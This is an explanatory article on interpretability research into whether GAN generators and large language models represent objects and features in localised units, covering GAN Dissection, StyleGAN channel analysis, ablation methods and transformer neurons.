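# Localised features in generative adversarial networks, and whether very large language models have them

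## What does it mean for a feature to be localised?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn in competition. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The discriminator's scores guide the generator's training. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers examined several of these generators and found that small sets of internal components match recognisable objects such as trees and doors. Switching off the components for an object removes it from the image, and switching them on adds it.

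Whether large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, have the same organisation depends on what "localised" means. Researchers use the word for at least four properties. A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents, such as "tree" in a picture or "plural subject" in a sentence. To locate a feature, we first need to know what places a network has.

### Inside a GAN generator

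The first dissection studies worked on Progressive GAN, a generator introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017). Its input is a list of 512 random numbers. The first layer turns the list into a coarse 4 × 4 grid with 512 numbers in each cell. Later layers double the grid's width and height, to 8 × 8, then 16 × 16 and so on, until the last one produces a picture of up to 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A new random list gives a new picture. The discriminator reduces a picture to a single score, and developers normally discard it after training.

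Nearly all of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, mostly 3 × 3 cells here, across the whole grid, and each filter computes one number at every position. The numbers from one filter make up a channel, and the grid they form is the channel's featuremap. So a channel has a value at every image position because the same filter is applied at every position. A bigger grid needs no new weights, so a layer with 512 channels in and 512 out has about 2.4 million parameters whether its grid is 4 × 4 or 32 × 32. The layers also preserve the spatial arrangement of the cells, so the top left of a coarse grid mostly shapes the top left of the finished picture.

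A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activations, which are the values the layer computes for a given input. In a convolutional generator, a unit is one whole channel, as *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines it, so a layer with 512 channels has 512 units regardless of its spatial resolution.

A unit in an image classifier may detect a lampshade in an existing picture, but a generator's units become active before there is a picture. As Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a lampshade unit in a generator is therefore part of the computation that draws the lampshade.

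### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Almost all current models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a series of additions. Each token starts as a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts this total into scores for the next token.

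Each layer makes two additions. The attention block brings in information from the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content. The MLP block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix A, which gives a much wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function g to every hidden value on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix B to return to the original width:

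MLP(x) = g(xA)B

The hidden values g(xA) are the neurons. Each neuron has a column of A, which acts as a pattern to match against the residual stream, and a row of B, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. A coordinate of the residual stream is also a unit, but Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that have passed through a nonlinearity.

### Four meanings of "localised"

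In the simplest, spatial sense, a feature is localised when a unit is active where the object appears in the picture. Bau and colleagues found a unit like this for tables in a generator of dining-room pictures. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the picture, marked the area above a threshold, and compared it with the area that a separate image-labelling network identified as table. The overlap was 34% of the total area covered by the two regions, across tables that differed considerably in colour, shape and the angle from which they were seen.

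This kind of localisation is easy to get in a convolutional network because the architecture already arranges each channel's activations in a spatial map. Training still has to produce a channel that concerns tables, but a channel that helps to draw tables will tend to be active where the tables appear in the image.

In text, the nearest counterpart to image position is token position. The same MLP weights run at every token, so a neuron has a value at every token just as a channel has one at every cell. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), researchers in early work on neurons took a high value at a position as a sign that the feature was present there. Position can matter a great deal. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion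 parameters, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and found a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. But token position is only partly like image position. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the vector at one position may hold information about the whole preceding text. And a feature such as "this passage is in French" has no particular place in a sentence.

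A feature is localised in units if one unit, or a few, carry most of it. In a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could remove most of the people from the pictures by switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Localisation in units differs from spatial localisation, even within one network. In the dining-room generator, 31 of a layer's 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. Each of these units is tied to a region of the picture, but the table feature as a whole is spread across them.

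Other researchers look for localisation in the weights. Activations change with every input, but weights stay fixed after training, so anything a model stores between uses must be in the weights. Meng and colleagues developed a method that can make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris by changing one matrix in one MLP block. The change is "rank-one", meaning that it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. The method treats the whole matrix as a memory that returns a stored vector when given the right input vector, so no single neuron has to represent the Space Needle. Researchers dispute whether a successful edit shows where the model originally stored the fact.

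Finally, units may form groups, with related features or abilities drawing on the same units. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks from the same domain, such as language or reasoning about physical objects, had an average overlap of 12.9% in these neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. These groups are not separate regions of the network, since the neurons for all four domains in the study sat mostly in the same middle-to-late layers. Position within an MLP block is also arbitrary, because shuffling the neurons together with their weights gives the same model.

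### Why a matching unit may not be a cause

If a unit is active wherever a generator draws a tree, the unit may make the tree appear, or an earlier component may cause both the tree and the unit's activity while later layers don't use the unit. A good match between the unit and the object is consistent with both explanations.

Mismatches between a unit's activity and the picture support the same conclusion. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues describe a "window" unit whose peak activity predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture contains a large window. They also show pictures of kitchens with windows where this unit is inactive, so other units must have been enough to draw those windows.

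To find out what a unit does, researchers intervene. In an ablation they force the chosen units to zero, or to their average value, leave the others as they were, and let the remaining layers run. If r is the output of a layer and f stands for all the layers after it, the ordinary picture is f(r), and the ablated picture is f(r) with some channels of r set to zero. A segmentation program then counts the tree pixels in both. Insertion is the opposite operation: force the units to a fixed high value and see whether trees appear. *GAN Dissection* combines the two in one number, the average causal effect:

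effect = average tree area with the units forced on − average tree area with the units forced off

Ablation shows how far the network depends on the units, and insertion shows whether activating them is enough to produce the object in that setting.

Whether units seem important can depend on what is measured after removing them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that, in image classifiers, removing units selective for one class harms overall accuracy no more than removing other units does. But overall accuracy averages over every class, so it can hide a large loss in one. Bau and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) tested a classifier that sorts pictures into 365 types of scene. From a layer of 512 units, they removed the 20 that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from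 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, while accuracy over all scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

Setting a unit to zero can also mislead, because zero may lie far outside the unit's normal range. The damage may then come from giving later layers an unusual input rather than from removing the feature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses average values in its main tests. Han and colleagues swap in the value that a neuron takes on a slightly altered version of the same problem, and report similar results with averages and zeros. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information.

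Researchers can also ablate everything except a small set of units. If the model still performs the task, that set is a candidate circuit, meaning a small set of units and connections that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on one task. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two members of a circuit, so their circuits are localised by token position as well as by unit.

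### When features and units do not line up

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. Small circuits of neurons are still possible, and Arora and colleagues have since found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the performance of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on a test of subject-verb agreement.

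The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes storing extra features in the residual stream, which is a form of compression, from computing with more features than there are neurons, which is harder to explain.

A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as half of one neuron's activation plus a third of another's. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. In the best-known example, which uses word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

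Is there any reason to expect features on the network's own axes, its native basis, and not along some other set of directions? In part of the network there is. Ferrando and colleagues give the argument. Take two matrices in a row with nothing between them, so that the output is xAB. Apply any rotation R in the middle and undo it afterwards, and the output is unchanged:

(xAR)(R⁻¹B) = xAB

The middle coordinates are then arbitrary. If a nonlinearity g acts on each coordinate separately between the matrices, the trick fails, because g(xAR) generally differs from g(xA)R. The coordinates then form what researchers call a privileged basis, a set of axes that features tend to line up with because of the architecture or the training. By this argument, MLP neurons form a privileged basis, and so do the channels of Progressive GAN, which also have a coordinate-by-coordinate nonlinearity. Neurons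 are therefore a fairer comparison with GAN units than residual-stream coordinates are. However, Elhage and colleagues stress that features often fail to line up with a privileged basis.

When individual neurons or channels don't match a feature, researchers can search for directions instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts neurons, channels, directions and SAE entries all as "units". This broad definition is convenient for comparing explanations, but it would make it too easy to call a GAN's features localised, since a researcher could construct a unit to fit the feature. The tree and door units were striking because they were already channels in the generator.

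### How large is "very large"?

Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, or adjustable weights. Progressive GAN's generator has 23.1 million, and its successor StyleGAN has 26.2 million, according to *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) presents a later and larger GAN, GigaGAN, which has one billion parameters, 36 times as many as StyleGAN2.

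Even that is small for a language model. Much of the research on language-model internals uses models with about one to ten billion parameters, such as GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. The 123-billion-parameter model in Han and colleagues' study is unusually large for this work.

The leading models with published sizes are far bigger. The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* lists 1.6 trillion parameters for both DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which its developer Moonshot describes as the largest model with downloadable weights. OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not disclose their models' sizes. "Very large" in late 2026 therefore means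 roughly a trillion parameters or more, with models of a few hundred billion just below. Kimi K3 has about 23 times as many parameters as the largest model Han and colleagues tested, 350 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and 120,000 times as many as the Progressive GAN generator.

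## What did researchers find when they dissected GANs?

Bau and colleagues presented *GAN Dissection* in 2019 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They studied how a generator stores what it has learned about objects, mainly using Progressive GANs, each trained to generate images of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms.

The activations r of a layer are the only input to f, the layers after it, so r must contain everything that f needs to draw a table. The table could depend on a few identifiable channels or on a pattern across all 512. To find out which, the researchers first matched single units with objects, and then switched sets of units off and on.

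### Matching a unit with an object

A unit's featuremap is much coarser than the picture. In layer 4 the map has 8 × 8 cells while the picture has 256 × 256 pixels, so one cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The method enlarges the map to the picture's size, and the part above a threshold is the unit's mask, M. S is the region that the segmentation network (the separate image-labelling network) recognises as table. The score for the match is the intersection over union, or IoU:

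IoU = E|M ∧ S| / E|M ∨ S|

Here |M ∧ S| is the number of pixels in both regions, |M ∨ S| is the number in at least one of them, and E is an average over randomly generated pictures.

Suppose (the totals are invented) that the unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the table covers 500, and 230 pixels lie in both. The union is 400 + 500 − 230 = 670 pixels, so the IoU is 230/670 = 0.34. The mask covers 46% of the table, and 57.5% of the mask lies on the table, so an IoU of 0.34 is a better match than it may seem. A perfect score is impossible anyway, because an 8 × 8 map is too coarse to trace a table's outline.

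A threshold that is too low would mark the whole picture, and one that is too high would mark almost nothing. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the ratio I/H. I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about where the tables are, and H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the mask and the table region together. The ratio is 0 if the two regions are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. They set the threshold on different pictures from those used for the final score, so that the tuning would not inflate it.

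The segmentation network recognised 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The researchers added more parts by cutting the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves. They then gave each unit the label with the highest IoU.

The 0.34 in the example is the actual score of the table unit in the dining-room generator, unit 65 of layer 3. A sofa unit in layer 4 of the living-room generator scored 0.29. The dining-room layer had 31 units for tables and table parts, and 65 of the 512 units in the living-room layer were for sofas.

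The thresholds for counting a unit were fairly low. When the researchers compared types of scene, they required an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. If sofas covered 10% of all pixels and a unit's mask covered a random 10%, the two would still share about 1% of pixels out of the 19% in either region, an IoU of 0.053. They would also agree on 82% of pixels, mostly because most pixels are in neither region. A random mask could therefore pass both thresholds, so the counts need some human checking.

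The researchers asked people to describe the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. For each unit, between five and nine people saw the parts of pictures where it was most active and described it in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The automatic method gave 154 of these 201 units a confident label. It chose the same word as the people for 104 of them, and most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". When other people rated the automatic labels, most raters accepted 149 of the 154.

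People's labels for units sometimes differed from the segmentation network's. People thought one unit represented sofas because they saw only the 20 pictures that activated it most, but across 1,000 pictures it was active mostly on ceilings. A unit's strongest examples can therefore give the wrong idea of what it usually responds to. Another unit responded to the white stripes that letterboxing leaves at the top and bottom of a picture. The segmentation network had no label for these stripes, so the automatic method can miss a unit with an obvious meaning.

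The remaining 311 units, about 61% of the layer, had no description that half of the people who looked at them agreed on, even though the layer had many object units.

The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper reports that its average IoU is 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so its errors may account for some of the mismatch between a unit and an object. It does worse on unrealistic pictures. It labelled parts of an older GAN's distorted bedrooms as "sky", "ground" and "building", and the researchers had to exclude the units most active in the worst pictures to remove these labels.

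A random mixture of channels might match tables just as well as a single channel does. Matching single channels alone can't rule this out, so researchers test it by rotating the units.

### Where the object units are

In the living-room generator, the first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects, except for two with a bias towards the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In the image classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, units for whole objects were instead most common in the last convolutional layer, since a classifier takes pixels as input rather than producing them as a generator does.

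The objects that units drew depended on the type of scene the generator produced. The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. Bau and colleagues' project page gives examples from a church generator, in which unit 365 of layer 4 draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers. The generators learned from only photographs and the discriminator's scores, without labels for any of these objects.

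The object units also developed gradually, as a result of learning. Bau and colleagues examined a bedroom generator at several points during its training and found that, over time, more units matched objects and the matches became closer.

They also compared three versions of Progressive GAN. The second version gave the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch differ, which makes near-copies easier to detect. This raised the number of different objects, parts and materials with matching units by more than 40%. The third version also rescaled the activations at each position, and had 19% more matching units. Picture quality improved along with the number of matching units, but three closely related models are weak evidence that one causes the other.

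### Searching for the units that cause an object

In the second stage, Bau and colleagues ablated and inserted units. The fixed value for an insertion, k, was each unit's average activation at positions where the object is present. They scored a set of units by its average causal effect, δ, which is the object's average area with the units on minus its average area with them off. They also divided this difference by the object's usual area, which makes rare objects comparable with common ones. If doors usually cover 2% of the area, and cover 3% with the units on and 0.5% with them off, the effect is 2.5% divided by 2%, or 1.25. (These figures are invented too.)

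The next task is to choose the units. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20, so trying them all is impossible. The researchers instead gave each unit a dial, α, between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the intervention acts on it:

partial ablation: r becomes (1 − α)r

partial insertion: r becomes αk + (1 − α)r

Take a unit with an activation of 2, a k of 5 and a dial at 0.8. Partial ablation reduces its activation to 0.4, and partial insertion raises it to 4.4. Because the dials move continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 at once. Each step draws some random pictures and positions, measures how much of the object appears and disappears, and turns the dials in the direction that increases the effect. The quantity to minimise is

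−δ + λ‖α‖₂

where the second term is a penalty for using large dial settings, and λ controls its weight. Without the penalty, the search could simply turn up every dial.

To make the search more practical, the researchers set the starting dials from the IoU scores, with the best-matching unit's dial at 1 and the others in proportion. They also concentrated on useful positions, half where the object was already present and half where it would appear if every unit were set to k. Otherwise, most of the positions in a search for door units would have been grass and sky.

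At the end, the researchers kept the 20 units with the highest dial settings and set the other dials to zero. They used 20 for every object and every generator to make comparisons fair, so the number is a convention and doesn't measure how many units an object depends on. As they removed more tree units from the church generator, more of the trees disappeared while the buildings remained. They concluded that objects tend to depend on more than one unit.

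The segmentation network both guides the search and scores the result, so the search could in principle find units that confuse the network without removing any trees. This seems unlikely, because the trees are visibly gone from the published pictures.

### Objects that stayed in the picture

In the conference-room generator, removing 20 units was enough to eliminate most of the people, curtains or windows. Removing 20 units for tables or chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it.

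How easily an object could be removed also depended on the type of scene. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 window units in each of five generators, each trained on a different type of scene. In conference rooms, the windows mostly disappeared. In some of the other scenes, they only became smaller or fewer, or were replaced by something similar, such as a painting. Windows in bedrooms were about as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms.

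The researchers hypothesise that an object is hard to remove when it is essential to the type of room. Conference rooms need chairs, and the researchers point out that building codes require windows in bedrooms. If nearly every training picture contains chairs, training does not push the generator to develop a set of units that controls whether they appear.

A simpler possibility is that chairs use more units. The living-room generator had 65 units for sofas, so removing 20 might well leave enough to draw one. Removing 20 units for each class can't distinguish between these explanations. Removing all the chair units might, although removing a large part of the layer could also damage the rest of the room. Either way, 20 units were not enough to control the furniture that defines the room.

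### Doors that would not appear in the sky

Insertion had a different limit, because it worked only in some locations. The researchers switched on 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator, at one position at a time. A door often appeared when the position was on a building, and its size, orientation and material suited the wall around it. Sometimes the insertion enlarged an existing door. Insertion worked well at positions with windows or bricks. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree, even though the researchers had set the same units to the same values.

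They then traced the effect of inserting a door by measuring how much every channel in each later layer changed compared with its usual size. The change grew through the network to a peak at layer 12, and its effect on layer 14 was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short record of a talk on this work, says that later layers can "veto" the door. The researchers listed how this happens among their open questions.

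Inserting a door in the sky may fail partly because the next layer computes its values from all 512 channels at a position and from the neighbouring positions. After the insertion, 20 channels have values typical of a door, but the other 492, and all the channels at the surrounding positions, still have values typical of the sky. The later layers never had to produce a door from such a combination during training. The 20 units are therefore enough for a door only when the other units already represent a suitable place for one, so the door is "in" the 20 units only in a limited sense.

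Bau and colleagues also built a demonstration called GAN Paint, in which each button, such as "door" or "brick", controls 20 units. The user brushes over part of a picture to add or remove an object. It has the same limits as the experiments, so brushing a door onto a tree usually does nothing.

### Units behind faulty pictures

Progressive GAN sometimes produces pictures with obvious faults, such as stains or half-transparent buildings. Bau and colleagues asked whether particular units were responsible. For each unit in layer 4, they looked at the ten pictures that activated it most strongly, and they flagged the 20 units whose pictures had the most noticeable faults. This took about ten minutes. Then they set those 20 units to zero.

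To measure the result, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. The method passes both collections through Inception, an image classifier, and records the activations of a late layer. It then calculates the mean and the covariance (how the values vary together) for each collection:

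FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated pictures, m′ and C′ are those of the real ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one activation, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower FID means the generated pictures are statistically closer to the real ones.

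Removing the 20 artifact units cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People who compared the changed pictures with the originals found the changed picture more realistic 72.4% of the time when the artifact units were off, and 49.9% of the time, which means no preference, when random units were off. Since the generator can lose 20 random units of a layer's 512 with almost no effect on these measures, the improvement came from the particular units that the researchers chose.

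The researchers selected the 10,000 generated pictures for high activation in the artifact units, so the 16-point drop was measured on pictures where the faults were likely to be worst. The generator's typical output had less to gain. In the 2019 record of the talk, Bau and colleagues give different values for what appears to be the same test: 52.87 before, 32.11 after, and 52.27 with random units removed. They don't explain the difference, but the pattern is the same.

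The usual way of calculating FID also has a bias that depends on the number of pictures, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated pictures, so a score of 43.16 from 10,000 isn't directly comparable with their scores. But all three scores in *GAN Dissection*'s test come from samples of the same size, and the bias is unlikely to account for a 16-point gap that human judgments support.

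The researchers also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and calculated the FID of that subset. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also on the list that people had made by hand.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues tested the automatic method on three Progressive GANs. They collected 1,000 faulty pictures from each GAN and compared the method with removing units at random and with a second method of their own. For the second method, they trained a classifier on pictures that people had labelled as faulty or normal, and used it to mark the faulty region of each picture. They then ranked units by their IoU with that region, treating the fault like any other object.

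FID of the faulty pictures (lower is better):

| Change to the generator | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units that match the faulty region off | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |

The automatic method helped with churches and bedrooms, but for faces it was worse than random removal. This wasn't an exact repeat of the earlier experiment. Tousi and colleagues report a setting of 20% of the units for these tests, or about 100 in a layer of 512. Removing that many units may be why even random removal did harm.

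Their closer look at the church generator supports the view that one visible property can involve many units. Each type of fault involved several units. To remove one texture error, they had to pick out 15 units by hand, because the automatically ranked top 20 had missed some of them. Removing more units shrank a stain in the corner of another picture but also damaged the trees and the church. So the units behind the faults evidently also helped produce normal parts of the picture, or ranked close to units that did.

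### What the 2020 paper changed

Bau and colleagues studied generators again in their *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper, which also covered the classifier experiments. They simplified the method in two ways. In the matching stage, the threshold no longer depended on the object, and a unit's mask was the 1% of positions, across all pictures, where it was most active. For the interventions they describe, they chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for the object instead of searching over dials.

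The new threshold makes IoU scores from the two papers hard to compare, because under it a low score may only mean that the object is large. If a mask covers 1% of all pixels and an object covers 10%, even a mask that lies entirely on the object has an IoU of only 1/10. The cut-off for a match was 0.04, so an object that fills more than a quarter of the pixels could never match any unit.

The main findings held after the change. In a kitchen generator with 15 convolutional layers, object units were again most common in a middle layer, this time layer 5. The researchers counted 19 units there for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. An oven unit was active for ovens of various styles, so the units weren't tied to fixed patterns of pixels.

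For the church generator, they measured removal over 10,000 pictures. Switching off the 20 units in layer 4 that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. This is a large effect for about 4% of the layer's units, and it shows that the earlier result didn't depend on the elaborate search. But the other 492 units still produced nearly half as many tree pixels as before.

Where a tree disappeared, the walls and windows behind it came into view. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building that the finished picture hides. That may be right, but the later layers could instead fill the gap with a plausible wall once the tree signal has gone, and we can't tell which happens from the pictures alone.

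The researchers also repeated the door experiment on 10,000 pictures, switching on 20 door units at every position of the feature map. As in the smaller test, doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

Each generator in both papers drew only one type of scene. The kitchen generator could use all 512 units of a layer for the contents of kitchens, which may have made it easier for some units to specialise in stoves. These experiments can't show what happens in a network that draws far more kinds of object, as some later generators do.

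## Did the finding hold in later image generators?

Later image generators differ in architecture, range of subjects or both from the Progressive GANs that Bau and colleagues studied. StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2 kept the convolutional layers but changed how the random input reaches them. BigGAN draws many classes of object, and the user picks the class. Diffusion models, which have since replaced GANs for most image generation, draw whatever a written prompt describes, and many newer ones are transformers.

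### Style values in StyleGAN

In Progressive GAN the 512 random numbers, z, enter at the first layer only. StyleGAN first passes z through a small eight-layer network, which turns it into a second list of 512 numbers, w. The convolutional layers start from a fixed input, the same for every picture, and w enters at every layer. Each layer converts w into style values with its own learned matrix A and offset b:

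s = Aw + b

StyleGAN2 has one style value per channel. This value multiplies the channel's filter weights, which strengthens or weakens the channel's effect on the picture. A StyleGAN2 that generates 1024 × 1024 pictures has 9,088 style values, of which 6,048 act on featuremaps and 3,040 on the layers that convert featuremaps into colours.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, asked whether a single style value controls a single visible property. In the dissection studies, Bau and colleagues could force units on at chosen positions, but a style value has no position and acts across the whole picture. If raising a style value changes only the hair, the channel it controls must be active mainly in the hair, or its activity elsewhere must make no difference to the later layers.

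To find such channels, the researchers calculated how strongly each cell of a 32 × 32 grid over the picture responds to a small change in each style value. They marked the most responsive cells, taking as many cells as the region of interest contains, and compared this mask G with the region M:

overlap = |G ∧ M| / |M|²

Dividing by the square of the region's size favours small regions. A mask that covers 40 cells of a 50-cell mouth scores 40/2,500, or 0.016. A mask that covers 400 cells of a 500-cell background scores only 0.0016, although both masks cover 80% of their region. A channel counted as locally active if the same region scored highest in most of 1,000 pictures and no other region scored highest more than half as often.

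| StyleGAN2 trained on | Channels tested | Locally active | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes, hair |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed |

Most of these channels were in the middle layers, as in Progressive GAN. None of the 3,040 style values for the colour layers had a local effect.

The high figure for faces may be partly due to the training photographs, which are carefully aligned, as Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *GANSpace*. Hair is always near the top and the mouth is always in about the same place, so a channel tied to the top of the picture, whatever is there, could be mistaken for a hair channel. The positions of beds and windows vary much more, so a channel is less likely to pass the bedroom test by accident.

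A channel can have a local effect without being a meaningful control. Wu and colleagues examined the 20 most localised channels for each part of the face and judged 19 of the eyebrow channels to be meaningful controls, but only six of the eye channels.

### From an attribute to a channel

The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting with an attribute such as grey hair. They collected 1,000 generated faces that clearly had it and looked for style values that were unusual in those faces. To score each style value, they measured how many standard deviations it was from its normal average in each face, then divided the mean of these deviations by their spread. If a style value is on average three standard deviations above normal in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5, it scores 6. A high score means that the value is consistently unusual in faces with the attribute.

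They ranked the channels by this score and checked the top 30 by hand for each of 26 attributes. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself, and in 14 of those cases the top-ranked channel did so. They found exactly one such channel for grey hair. Channel 479 in layer 12 appears in their list for both black and blond hair, so it presumably controls how dark or light the hair is.

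They found no single channel that cleanly controlled any of the other ten attributes, which include "chubby", "high cheekbones" and "young". There were separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, so the generator seems to have several units for the visible signs of age but no unit for age itself.

The count of 16 is a little rough. It leaves out the single channels for arched and bushy eyebrows, which the earlier search by region had found but the search by attribute missed. It also includes the earring channel, even though that channel changes the apparent gender of the face too.

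Wu and colleagues measured the separation by training predictors to recognise attributes from z, from w or from the style values. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate is relevant to at most one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate, so it is the closest measure of localisation in units. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness |
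|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The style values' higher score does not seem to come just from their number, though having more values does give a predictor more chances to find a single good one. The researchers tested a version of w with a separate copy for each layer, 9,216 numbers in all, and its completeness was 0.64, against 0.81 for the style values on the same pictures.

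This is good evidence that localised units exist in generators other than Progressive GAN. But it mostly shows that one channel is enough to turn the hair grey, rather than that the generator needs that channel to draw grey hair.

### Controls that involve many coordinates

Other researchers found equally usable controls without looking for units. Shen, Yang and colleagues generated 500,000 faces for *InterFaceGAN* (2020) and had a classifier score them for five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of them to fit a linear support vector machine. This finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points. The control is the direction n at right angles to that boundary, and adding a multiple of n to z changes the attribute. With Progressive GAN, the boundaries correctly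 classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces and over 75% of the remaining 480,000, many of which were ambiguous.

The directions often had side effects. Adding glasses also made people look older, which matches the photographs the generator learned from. Shen and colleagues could reduce this by removing from the glasses direction n₁ its overlap with the age direction n₂:

new direction = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

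GANSpace finds directions without a classifier. Härkönen and colleagues drew random values of w and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A person then looks at what each direction does and names it. In a generator of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and the background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead had no such distinctive effect.

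Applying a direction to only some of the layers often made its effect more specific. One component for faces changed both head rotation and gender, but when the researchers applied it to only the first three layers, it mostly just rotated the head. Some directions still worked only on certain images. The direction for wrinkles aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's, much as the door units had no effect in the sky.

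Härkönen and colleagues also studied BigGAN, which is a better test of networks that generate many kinds of thing. Some of its components had the same effect, such as zooming in, in every class they tried. The meaning of others depended on the class. A component that makes the picture bluer might suggest winter in one class and night in another.

### Why a useful direction doesn't settle the matter

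Controls spread over hundreds of coordinates are not evidence against localised units. Suppose that grey hair depends on a single style channel, whose value is s₁ = a·w + b, where a is a list of 512 numbers. The quickest way to raise s₁ is to move w along a, which changes almost every coordinate of w. A search in w will therefore find a widely spread direction even though one channel controls grey hair. The search would also find a single direction if grey hair depended equally on a thousand channels, so we can't tell from the direction which case we are in.

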